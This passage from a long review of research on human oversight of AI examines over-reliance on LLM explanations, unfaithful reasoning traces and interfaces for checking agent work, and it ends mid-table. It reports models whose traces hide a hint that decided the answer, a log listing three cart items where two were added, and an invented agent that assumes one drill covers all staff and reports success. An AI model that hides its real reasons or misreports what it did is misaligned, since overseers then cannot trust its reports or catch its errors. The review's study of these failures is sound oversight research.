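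$$D = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

Here it is 0.1 in both cases. A study that looked only at right answers would report a rise from 60 to 80 per cent and miss the equal rise in over-reliance.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both acceptance rates. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but easy enough to follow when explained. For each person, four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

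The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One saw only the problem and the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answer
- a summary of that trace by another model
- an argument that the answer was right, which a model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

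| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

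Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for traces. People with the trace accepted far more right answers than people with no explanation, but no more wrong ones, and they judged as many answers correctly as the two-sided group. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion somewhat better, because acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers, though much more for the right ones.

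Palod and colleagues also claim in their introduction that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with no explanation. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but by that measure it was slightly lower with every kind of explanation (40.9 to 43.9 per cent across four groups) than with none (47.3 per cent).

The statistical tests compare each group with the group shown two-sided arguments. The odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were 1.73 times as high in the one-sided group as in the two-sided group (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70, p = 0.017). The odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times as high with no explanation as with two-sided arguments (0.53 to 0.97, p = 0.032). The difference in accepting wrong answers between the trace and two-sided groups could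 be due to chance (p = 0.139).

Even the 7.3-percentage-point gain over no explanation is uncertain, since a simpler calculation in the paper's appendix gives an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The researchers also ran 15 such comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance. The best-supported finding is that people accept fewer wrong answers when they see arguments for and against an answer than when they see only an argument for it.

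Two-sided arguments have a drawback, because the model writes a case against an answer even when the answer is right. For a correctly solved integral, the objections were mostly that somebody might have misapplied a rule or got a sign wrong. Such doubts matter more when nearly all answers are right than when half are wrong, as in this study. If a model were right 90 per cent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would judge 66 per cent of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 72 per cent with the trace. If they accepted every answer, they would judge 90 per cent correctly. People would probably trust a more reliable model more, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

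Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. The one-sided argument got the most positive responses, 83 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent for the trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument from the question and answer alone, with no record of R1's reasoning. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time and judged 55.8 per cent of answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6 per cent of the time and judged 66.7 per cent correctly.

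### Over-reliance in other studies

Other research gives clearer evidence that explanations can cause over-reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations tended to increase people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions are one of the few ways to discover an error in a chat window, so people who are satisfied with an explanation can stop checking too early.

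Letting people choose their explanations doesn't necessarily prevent over-reliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could request explanations from a dashboard and others from a chat assistant, such as which facts mattered most or what minimal change to the application would reverse the prediction. Both groups clearly over-relied on the AI, and a chat assistant built on language-model agents made the over-reliance worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do. The study used a loan prediction model rather than a text generation system, but its explanations were available on request, much like a rationale that appears when a user clicks a button.

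By contrast, a language model's explanations raised people's accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent in a small study in *LLM4Trust* (2026). Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how much trust was warranted, with and without the explanations. But if a model is usually right, following it more often raises accuracy even when people get no better at spotting its mistakes.

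### Criticality: evidence attached to each claim

Instead of a longer explanation, an interface can give people something outside the model's text to check it against. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani built a tool that does this for decisions based on a long report (*Criticality*, 2026). The user uploads the report and asks a question, and the tool builds its reasoning in stages, including the goal, assumptions, points of view, a comparison of options, and consequences. The user can edit each stage before the tool generates the next.

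Criticality searches the report for passages relevant to each assumption, point of view, inference and consequence, and labels each passage on a five-level scale from strong support to strong contradiction. Clicking a passage opens it in the report. If the report contradicts an assumption or offers too little support, the tool switches the assumption off and fades it. The next stage uses only claims that are switched on.

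In the paper's example, a computer science student named Marcus uses a 290-page report on the future of jobs to choose a specialism. Criticality switches off an assumption about how quickly people can learn technical skills because a chart in the report weakly contradicts it. Marcus opens the chart, decides that the assumption should reflect his own situation rather than the report, and switches it back on. Because the assumption is linked to the chart, he can see the evidence he is overruling, though he could still be wrong to overrule it.

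To compare options, the user gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 10, and the tool adds up the weighted scores:

$$S_j=\sum_k w_k\,s_{jk}$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the score of option $j$ on criterion $k$. Suppose one career scores 0.9 for pay and 0.3 for how quickly Marcus could learn it, while another scores 0.6 and 0.8 (the numbers are invented). With weights of 8 for pay and 3 for learning speed, the first career wins by 8.1 to 7.2. If Marcus raises the weight for speed to 8, the second wins by 11.2 to 9.6. The ranking updates as he moves the slider, and he can open any score to see how the tool calculated it.

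In a within-subject study, 13 people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, OpenAI's reasoning model in its usual chat window, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who didn't know which tool was used gave higher marks to the rationales written with Criticality. Participants often preferred Criticality and said they could steer and repair the reasoning as it developed. Chang and colleagues call these findings qualitative insights, which seems appropriate given the small sample.

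Blind ratings are better evidence than preferences, but a better rationale doesn't necessarily mean a better decision. Criticality also drafts a summary with a recommendation, trade-offs and links to evidence, so some of the quality the raters saw may have come from the tool's text rather than the user's thinking. The comparison can't separate the effect of the evidence links from the effects of the staged reasoning, the weights or the advice on each stage.

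Evidence links can lead users to trust output too readily. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites studies in which users tended to trust output with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Criticality makes a fabricated passage easy to expose because the link leads to the place in the report. However, the label could still be wrong, and a row of green bars may lead users not to open the passages.

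People may not ask for the kind of help that makes them think harder. Before building the tool, Chang and colleagues interviewed five professionals about early designs. Four wanted direct recommendations, one preferred probing questions, and none wanted provocative challenges. Yet *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that pointing out possible flaws in users' own arguments reduced over-reliance in a house-price task. This took more mental effort than ordinary AI advice, so users might well switch such a feature off if they could.

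### When the trace omits what decided the answer

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' behaviour more self-consistent, describes the process in two steps:

$$c\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid p),\qquad a\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid p,c)$$

The model writes a trace $c$ in response to a prompt $p$, then an answer $a$ based on both. Something in the prompt can therefore determine the answer without appearing in the trace.

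Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others in which, when reasoning models relied on a hint, their traces disclosed this less than 20 per cent of the time.

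Other tests interfere with the trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, such as asking for an answer without reasoning, or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed that reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites recent evidence that models often keep writing "performative" reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

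Traces are not always this misleading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites 2025 research suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. The trace of a long calculation may therefore be more informative than the reasons given for a judgement the model could have made without reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, although it tested only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. The same review warns that a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors.

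An interface can't reveal a cause that is missing from the text it displays, such as a planted hint that decided the answer but doesn't appear in the trace. The graphs and stepped formats helped people find wrong steps because those steps were in the text. Many users don't see the original trace, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead, according to Palod and colleagues. A summary may leave out more, and so may the reports that agents write about their own work.

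A more direct check is to change the prompt and run the model again. Suppose the fire-drill manager asks whether to hold the next drill on Tuesday or Thursday, and the prompt includes staffing figures and a remark that the director likes Thursdays. The model recommends Thursday and cites only the staffing figures. The manager could delete the remark and see whether the recommendation changes. *Position* instead describes testing the stated reason, which here would mean changing the staffing figures to favour Tuesday. If the model still recommends Thursday, staffing probably wasn't decisive.

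One rerun is not enough, because random sampling can change the answer by itself. If the model recommended Thursday in 18 of 20 runs with the remark and 7 of 20 without it, the manager would have good evidence that the remark affected the recommendation. An interface could automate these reruns and show the two counts next to the model's stated reasons.

Some parts of a decision don't need this test. Criticality ranks options by simple arithmetic on visible weights and scores, so a user can see exactly why one option came first. But the scores depend on the tool's own assessment of the reasoning and evidence, so a user who wants to know the basis for them must still check generated text.

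## Guided sequences: tutorials, narrative support and decision trees

Users see evidence behind a button only if they think to press it. Guided narration shows everyone the same material in the same order, so they do not have to work out where to start, but it can also cause them to miss an error.

### Stories told with data

Segel and Heer (2010), in *Narrative Visualization*, analysed 58 graphics that tell a story with data, many of them from newspaper websites. They placed them on a spectrum from author-driven to reader-driven. A purely author-driven graphic has a fixed order, a lot of explanatory text and no interaction, like a film. A purely reader-driven one has no set order and no explanatory text, and the reader can explore it freely, as in an analysis program such as Tableau. Most of the examples were somewhere in between, and three mixtures were common:

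| Structure | How it works | A version for 20 fire-drill messages |
|---|---|---|
| Martini glass | A fixed introduction, then free exploration | Three panels present the memo and a typical message, then the manager can search all 20 |
| Interactive slideshow | A fixed series of slides, with some room to explore on each | One slide each for the day, the time and the place, with a filter on every slide |
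| Drill-down story | A general theme, from which the reader picks cases | A chart of the kinds of message, each of which opens with a short explanation |

The martini glass, named after its narrow stem and wide bowl, was the most common structure among the interactive examples. The drill-down story gives the reader more freedom, but the author still chooses which cases to offer.

Segel and Heer describe a *New York Times* slideshow that compares past White House budget forecasts with what happened. Each slide pairs a chart with text, such as a note that 80 per cent of deficit forecasts were too optimistic. Halfway through, a slider appears under the chart and moves by itself as the slides advance. Readers therefore see what the slider does before they are invited to use it, which Segel and Heer call a tacit tutorial. An interface for language models could introduce a temperature control in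 the same way, by moving it while the sample outputs change.

Segel and Heer suggest that data stories work best when readers can explore a little at set points without straying far from the story. They reached this view by studying designs and left readers' experience to later research.

Boy, Détienne and Fekete (2015), in *Storytelling in Information Visualizations*, tested part of the idea in three field experiments on a popular news and opinion site and a visualisation gallery. They added an introductory story to graphics that people could then explore, much like the martini glass structure. They expected the story to encourage exploration, but judging by clicks, hovering and time on the page, people who saw it explored no more than people who did not.

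This doesn't rule out a small effect. Less clicking isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a reader who has learned the main point from the introduction has less reason to look further. In oversight, though, that could be a problem. If the introduction shows the manager a typical message with the right day, the manager may never search the other 19. The experiments measured engagement, so they don't show whether the stories helped people understand the graphics.

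### Teaching beginners how a Transformer works

TransforLearn (2023) is the beginners' tutorial that Wang and colleagues tagged with all four groups of patterns. Learners can follow the Transformer's architecture layer by layer, or follow a language task from input to output. They can also view the operation and formula behind each layer, and change a predicted word to see how this affects later predictions.

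People in the tutorial's user study responded well to the interactions. The developers also observed that the tutorial helped participants complete the study tasks and grasp the key concepts. These results concern opinions and learning, and don't show whether the tutorial helps people catch errors.

Researchers could evaluate such a tutorial by randomly assigning some people to use it and others to read the same explanations as plain text for the same amount of time. Testing both groups on a mixture of right and wrong messages would show whether the guidance made people better at detecting errors.

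A general lesson about how models work may not help users find errors in a particular output. Training barely helped people recognise GPT-3 text, and a user who knows how a model picks its words still has to check a memo to know which day it gives. Students found more errors in maths solutions shown one step at a time, but they were stepping through the solutions they had to check, whereas a general lesson doesn't take users through the output in front of them.

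### Starting an analysis with a story

*Narrative Scaffolding* (Huang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) lets users write the narrative. Its users analyse tables of data rather than oversee a text generation system, although a language model drafts some of the text. In a survey of 48 people who regularly explore data, 44 said their reasoning often went unrecorded, and 25 said they abandoned questions without resolving them. The system therefore has analysts begin by writing down what they suspect.

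In the paper's example, a journalist called Amy is choosing spring travel destinations to recommend:

1. She writes a claim and clicks "Show View". The system matches her sentence to prepared chart templates and queries the data. For "Asia is cheaper but more crowded", it displays charts of cost and crowding.
2. She explores the charts and clicks "Capture". A language model drafts a sentence from her last five actions and her current claims, and she can add it to the story.
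3. Later she can't remember whether Porto was cheap all year or only in season. She reopens the charts linked to that sentence, notices that Porto does poorly on environmental quality, and qualifies her recommendation.
4. Bangkok turns out to have strong figures for cultural diversity, which don't fit her story of cheap but crowded cities. She creates a branch and develops both versions.

A timeline records how the user's claims change, and a board lists their questions as open, resolved or stalled. When the user finishes, the system turns the branches into a single article with links to the charts.

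Twenty people who used Power BI or Tableau at least weekly tried both this system and a conventional dashboard modelled on Power BI. Each participant used one tool to recommend places to live and the other to recommend travel destinations, with eight factors to consider in each task. Both tools turned words into charts in the same way.

| Measure (average per person) | Narrative Scaffolding | Dashboard |
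|---|---|---|
| Alternatives considered | 8.75 | 3.25 |
| Factors explored, out of 8 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Factors used in the decision | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Reflections on earlier reasoning | 14.8 | 6.5 |
| Share of reflections followed by an edit within 30 seconds | 35.2% | 58.8% |
| Confidence in defending the reasoning (1–7) | 5.90 | 3.15 |
| Confidence in presenting the conclusions (1–7) | 5.95 | 5.15 |

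The evidence is strongest for breadth, because it comes from what people did, and sessions with the two tools took nearly the same time (about 32 and 30 minutes). With the system, people looked at more factors and used more of them. But the system combines branching, a timeline, a board and links to charts, so the study can't show which of these caused the increase.

The increase in reflection is harder to interpret. Rereading individual sentences rose by a factor of only 1.2, whereas reviewing open questions rose by a factor of 13, and the dashboard had no board of open questions to review. Multiplying the counts by the edit rates gives about 5.2 reflections per session that led to a quick edit, compared with 3.8 for the dashboard, a much smaller gain than in total reflections. Huang and colleagues rightly reply that a useful reflection may simply confirm a conclusion, but the counts don't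 distinguish a careful check from a glance.

The study measured defensibility only by participants' own ratings. Participants felt much better able to defend their reasoning, but the difference in their confidence about presenting their conclusions could be due to chance (p = 0.112). Nobody else looked for weaknesses in the recommendations, so the abstract's claim of "more defensible narratives" is a claim about participants' confidence.

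Participants also recorded more than twice as many insights with the system, 15.65 compared with 6.85. Some of these may have been sentences that the language model drafted and the participant accepted. The tasks had no correct answers, so the study could not show how many of the insights were sound.

Six visualisation experts separately rated the charts the system chose for 100 vague prompts. They agreed or strongly agreed that the charts matched the prompt's intent in 77 per cent of cases and supported further exploration in 79 per cent. The failures could be hard for a user to notice. For a prompt saying that some neighbourhoods were unexpectedly safe, one expert expected a search for outliers, but the system showed averages and correlations. Another expert described such results as "technically correct but superficial".

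Starting with a claim also encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The system searches for charts that fit the user's sentence, and the user then judges the sentence by those charts. Branches and the board of open questions can counteract this, but as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, users first have to notice that their thinking has narrowed.

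### Small decisions before the model starts

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, use a guided sequence for steering. Their users want a website but can't specify one in detail or check the finished code. The system therefore collects their wishes before any coding starts and turns them into a requirements document, which is also much easier to check than software. It works like this:

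1. A language model turns the user's request into a tree of topics. The top level always has five sections: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and reliability), user experience and business rules.
2. The model goes to the first unfinished topic at the end of a branch and asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. The user can also answer "DontKnow", which prompts a further explanation, or "DontCare", which prompts the model to skip the point or approach it differently.
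3. The model summarises the answers and adds the summary to a record of the user's preferences.
4. It revises the rest of the tree to fit the record, by adding, changing or removing topics, and returns to step 2.
5. When no topics are left, it writes the document.

Steps 3 and 4 make the process recursive. If $P_t$ is the summary from topic $t$, $M_t$ the record before it and $T_t$ the tree, then

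$$M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{P_t\},\qquad T_{t+1}=\mathrm{update}(T_t,\,M_{t+1})$$

Each answer therefore affects the document directly and also determines which questions come later.

In one example, a user asks for an authoritative Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru and elsewhere in Latin America. Under "product overview", the model lists product positioning, market analysis and business model. It starts with positioning and generates a question about who the ideal reader is. The user ranks professionals who follow current affairs above general readers, and puts politically engaged young people last, with a confidence of 0.8. The model then generates a question about where to invest in content, with data journalism, investigations, expert analysis and comparisons between countries as the options. The user chooses data journalism, with a confidence of 0.9.

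The resulting summary lists professionals as the main audience and data journalism as the site's distinguishing feature, and adds a slogan. The model marks positioning as complete and deletes market analysis from the tree, citing the user's preferences. The next topic is the business model.

Two short answers have settled a lot. The user is never asked to approve a deletion, and the model is instructed to leave completed topics unchanged when it updates the tree. If the user had misread the question about readers, the mistake would affect everything after it. Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated preferences can amplify an early misunderstanding.

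The example also shows how a list of options can omit something the user wants. The researchers based the example on a real Peruvian news site whose requirements include a professional fact-checking service as a core competitive advantage, but the question about competitive advantage did not offer fact-checking as an option. The topic could still have come up later, since the tree listed fact-checking tools under content review, though as an internal step for editors rather than a reason to read the site.

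### Results with simulated users and with one person

In the main experiment, DeepSeek R1 played the non-expert user in place of a human. Language models wrote 37 requirements documents based on real websites. Each document served as the user's true intent, and DeepSeek R1 could consult it when answering questions. Another language model scored the final document by the share of the intended requirements it met.

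| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models. The 54 per cent improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the rise from 0.359 to 0.554 with Gemini, where free conversation did worse than asking nothing. Compared with the coding tool, the gain was 19 per cent for Gemini and less than 4 per cent for Claude. The Gemini documents still missed about 45 per cent of the requirements, and the experiment included no comparison with documents by experts, though the abstract calls the tree's documents "expert-level".

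The overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the scores for the five sections. With GPT-5, the tree scored at most 12.8 points higher than free conversation in any one section, but 16.7 points higher overall. That shouldn't happen if both methods were scored on the same requirements with the same weights. If the five sections are averaged equally, the tree still scores higher, but its gain over free conversation falls from 33 to 18 per cent for GPT-5 and from 54 to 31 per cent for Gemini.

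A simulated user that can look up the right answer is easier to interview than real users, who may not know what they want until they see the options and who get tired. The researchers checked the simulation against people's answers to 272 questions. The human annotators agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, and where they agreed, DeepSeek R1 gave the same answer 68 per cent of the time.

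Claude Opus 4.5 then built websites from the documents. Sites built after the tree of decisions met 65.6 per cent of the requirements, compared with 33.8 per cent for those built without any questions, but the same model did the judging. Zhou and colleagues report that human judges, who scored the sites that worked, also preferred those built after the tree.

The human study had one participant, a hired non-expert who worked on 10 cases with GPT-5 using requirements that the researchers supplied. The documents met more of the requirements as the participant answered more questions, and the participant said that the method allowed detailed control. The study shows that a person can use the system, but without a comparison it doesn't show that the tree works better than an ordinary conversation of the same length, which would also supply more information as it went on.

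One of the printed human cases, a tool for monitoring website speed, illustrates such control. The model asked three questions, marked a recommended option for each, and told the user to accept the recommendation if unsure. The user accepted the recommendations for the alert style and the definition of "slow" but overrode the one for geographical coverage. Because two of the three decisions were the model's own suggestions, they are weak evidence of human steering. The resulting document omitted the programming interface and command-line tool that were in the intended requirements.

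### What a set order leaves out

A simple calculation shows when a guided route helps people catch errors. Let $c$ be the share of errors that lie on the route, $g$ the chance of catching an error on the route, $o$ the chance of catching one off it, and $f$ the chance of catching an error without guidance. The guided user catches more errors if

$$c\,g+(1-c)\,o>f$$

Take the invented values $g = 0.9$, $o = 0.1$ and $f = 0.5$. The route has to cover more than half of all errors. This threshold drops to a third if users look around more after the guided part and $o$ rises to 0.3, and it rises to 56 per cent if they stop looking and $o$ falls to zero.

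Designers can estimate $g$ by planting errors along the route and counting how many people catch them. The share $c$ is much harder to estimate, because a route covers the errors its designer expected. A martini glass structure is supposed to raise $o$ by ending with free exploration, but the field experiments suggest that an introduction alone won't make people explore more.

Training a system on users' reactions could further narrow the range of questions it asks. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask questions, with a penalty for every "DontCare" from a simulated user. The average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, but scores fell from 0.539 to 0.522 for non-functional requirements and from 0.524 to 0.496 for business rules. This is weak evidence of harm, because the training had not covered those two sections and neither score fell when GPT-5 took over the supporting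 tasks. The incentive is still a concern because non-experts are likely to dismiss questions about backups or data protection, and a model that learns to avoid such questions will make those decisions itself.

Some of this is easy to improve. The interface could show the whole tree, keep deleted topics visible in grey, and let the user restore them or reopen completed topics. This would fit Collins and colleagues' advice that guidance should come with reasons and let people opt out. Zhou and colleagues also instruct the model to ask, when needed, whether its questions cover what the user cares about. This is sensible, but it helps only with omissions the user can think of.

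Checking a few items outside the guided route would help with the others. After the guided panels, the interface could show the fire-drill manager three randomly chosen messages, in full and without commentary, to compare with the memo. The same check would be useful for a storyline display of a running agent, and even more useful for an agent's account of its own work, because there the system being overseen also chooses the route.

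## Checking what an agent did from its trace

An agent trace, unlike a guided tour, contains nearly everything the agent wrote and received, so someone checking a finished job can look up any step. But traces can be very long, and they record only what the agent did. Every line can be accurate even if the agent failed to look up something it should have.

### One unstated assumption

Suppose the manager asks an agent to tell all staff about next week's fire drill. The trace (invented) might look like this:

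| Step | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager's message | Email all staff about next week's fire drill |
| 2 | Tool call | Search the calendar for "fire drill", first result only |
| 3 | Result | Fire drill, Tuesday 10:00, car park, North building |
| 4 | Tool call | Get the "all staff" address list |
| 5 | Result | 200 addresses |
| 6 | Tool call | Email all 200: "The fire drill is on Tuesday at 10:00; please gather in the car park." |
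| 7 | Result | 200 emails sent |
| 8 | Agent's message | I have emailed all 200 members of staff about the fire drill. |

Sixty of the 200 people work in the South building, which has its own drill on Thursday. The agent assumed that one drill covered everyone, but no step states this assumption. A manager who compared steps 3 and 6 would find the same day, time and place in the email and the calendar entry, and the agent did send 200 emails. A second calendar search, for drills in any building, would reveal the mistake.

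Real cases can be far larger. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

### The existing list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check much shorter traces. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

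Magentic-UI lists the agent's plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions. It shows a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots next to this text, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Users can also intervene during a run, for instance by taking over the browser.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

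Most of the aquarium errors began when the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

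In the one wrong pizza order, the log listed three added items, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log. A trace contains both the agent's statements and the results of its actions, and here the participant could verify the statements only by checking the cart.

Participants found the text long and repetitive. Several focused on the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer looked unlikely. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway. Their standards also varied, and one participant accepted five of the six recipes as "probably good enough". The study tested only one interface, so it can't show how many of these errors a better display would have prevented.

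### Flowchart, citations or specification

In the second study, participants judged finished runs instead of starting their own. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study. They used three ways of summarising a trace:

- The flowchart showed the main actions as connected nodes, in order.
- The citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
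- The specification was a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by a list of assumptions the agent had made.

The researchers prepared all the summaries by hand and kept the full trace available. If the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, they ticked that requirement anyway. Each summary came with its own three questions, of which the agent had answered two wrongly and one correctly. Participants could also reply that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted this as correct for some questions.

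| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 91.7% | 390.5 s |
| Citation | 52.2% | 83.3% | 389.9 s |
| Specification | 65.2% | 100% | 524.8 s |

Judgements were most accurate with the specification, but it took more than two minutes longer per answer. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the flowchart and the specification are only six judgements apart. That gap could be due to chance or to easier questions, because each summary had different questions.

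Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Others pointed to the evidence on the screen, and some hadn't looked at every screenshot.

This may explain why the flowchart did worst here, although a graph of the actual calculations helped students find errors in maths solutions. A flowchart node such as "find reviews of the hike" would show that the agent looked for reviews, but not whether it read them correctly.

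Participants ranked the specification first for overall preference and the full Magentic-UI trace last, but those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first. Several people still valued the specification's list of assumptions, and one participant liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find. Another described the problem with following the agent's citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through".

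### Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement has a green tick if the agent met it, a yellow question mark if this is unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicts it. The list of assumptions appears below the requirements. Icons next to each item link to highlighted passages in the trace and to annotations on the screenshots. Selecting an icon, a passage or an annotation highlights the other two and scrolls to them, so these are linked views.

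Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the existing Magentic-UI trace, which had all the screenshots but no specification or highlights. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The researchers again wrote the specifications by hand and ticked whatever the agent claimed in the trace, whether or not it was true.

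| Measure | Existing trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 232.9 s | 221.3 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 270.8 s | 229.6 s |
| Confidence, all answers (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

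The paper doesn't give the counts in the first two rows, but they can be calculated from its percentages and averages. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. Both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers, so the new interface didn't help people catch any more errors.

People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The paper bases its claim that the interface speeds up error finding on this difference, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. Across all answers, people were only 12 seconds faster.

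Measured confidence rose more than measured accuracy, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish either increase or the difference between them. The paper reports each change as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. It was 0.56 for confidence (95 per cent interval −1.19 to 2.51) and 0.18 for accuracy (−0.52 to 0.94). The clearest change was in people's confidence when they missed an error, where $g$ was 0.85 and the interval (0.01 to 1.88) just excluded zero.

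The last two rows of the table worry me most. With the existing trace, people who accepted an answer were much less confident when it was wrong than when it was right, so their doubts were a useful sign of what to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally confident either way. The samples are small, but an interface that removes justified doubt makes oversight worse even if accuracy stays the same.

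Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly responsible, because some marked requirements the agent had not met. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as sums or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. On at least one task, every participant felt the agent had not been thorough enough. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

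The study may underestimate the interface's benefit. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which could have reduced the difference between conditions. People would be less likely to do that in everyday use, where they delegate tasks to save time.

*HANSEL* (2026) had a similar result when it tested an interactive view that selects evidence for people checking a web agent's answers. People checked answers more efficiently with the view. Their accuracy was 82.1 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the correct answer in 67.9 per cent of cases with the view and 60.7 per cent without it.

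### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

These studies recorded people's final judgements but did not count the checks that could have exposed an error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) counted such checks in *Looks Fine to Me*, where they asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent.

The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

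Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. The last column gives results for the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome:

| Oversight | What it means | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness | Confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where the defect remained |
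| Behavioural | What people did to check the work | Tests, code inspection, questions and similar actions | At least one check beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective | Whether people found and fixed the defect | Final code | Defect fixed in 28 of 71 tasks |

One task shows how people can check a lot and still miss a defect. The program had to add up each gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. A test with a £30 charge and a £30 refund would expose it, because the total should be zero and the faulty program would return 30.

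The researchers traced where people's checks broke down in the 43 tasks where the defect remained:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
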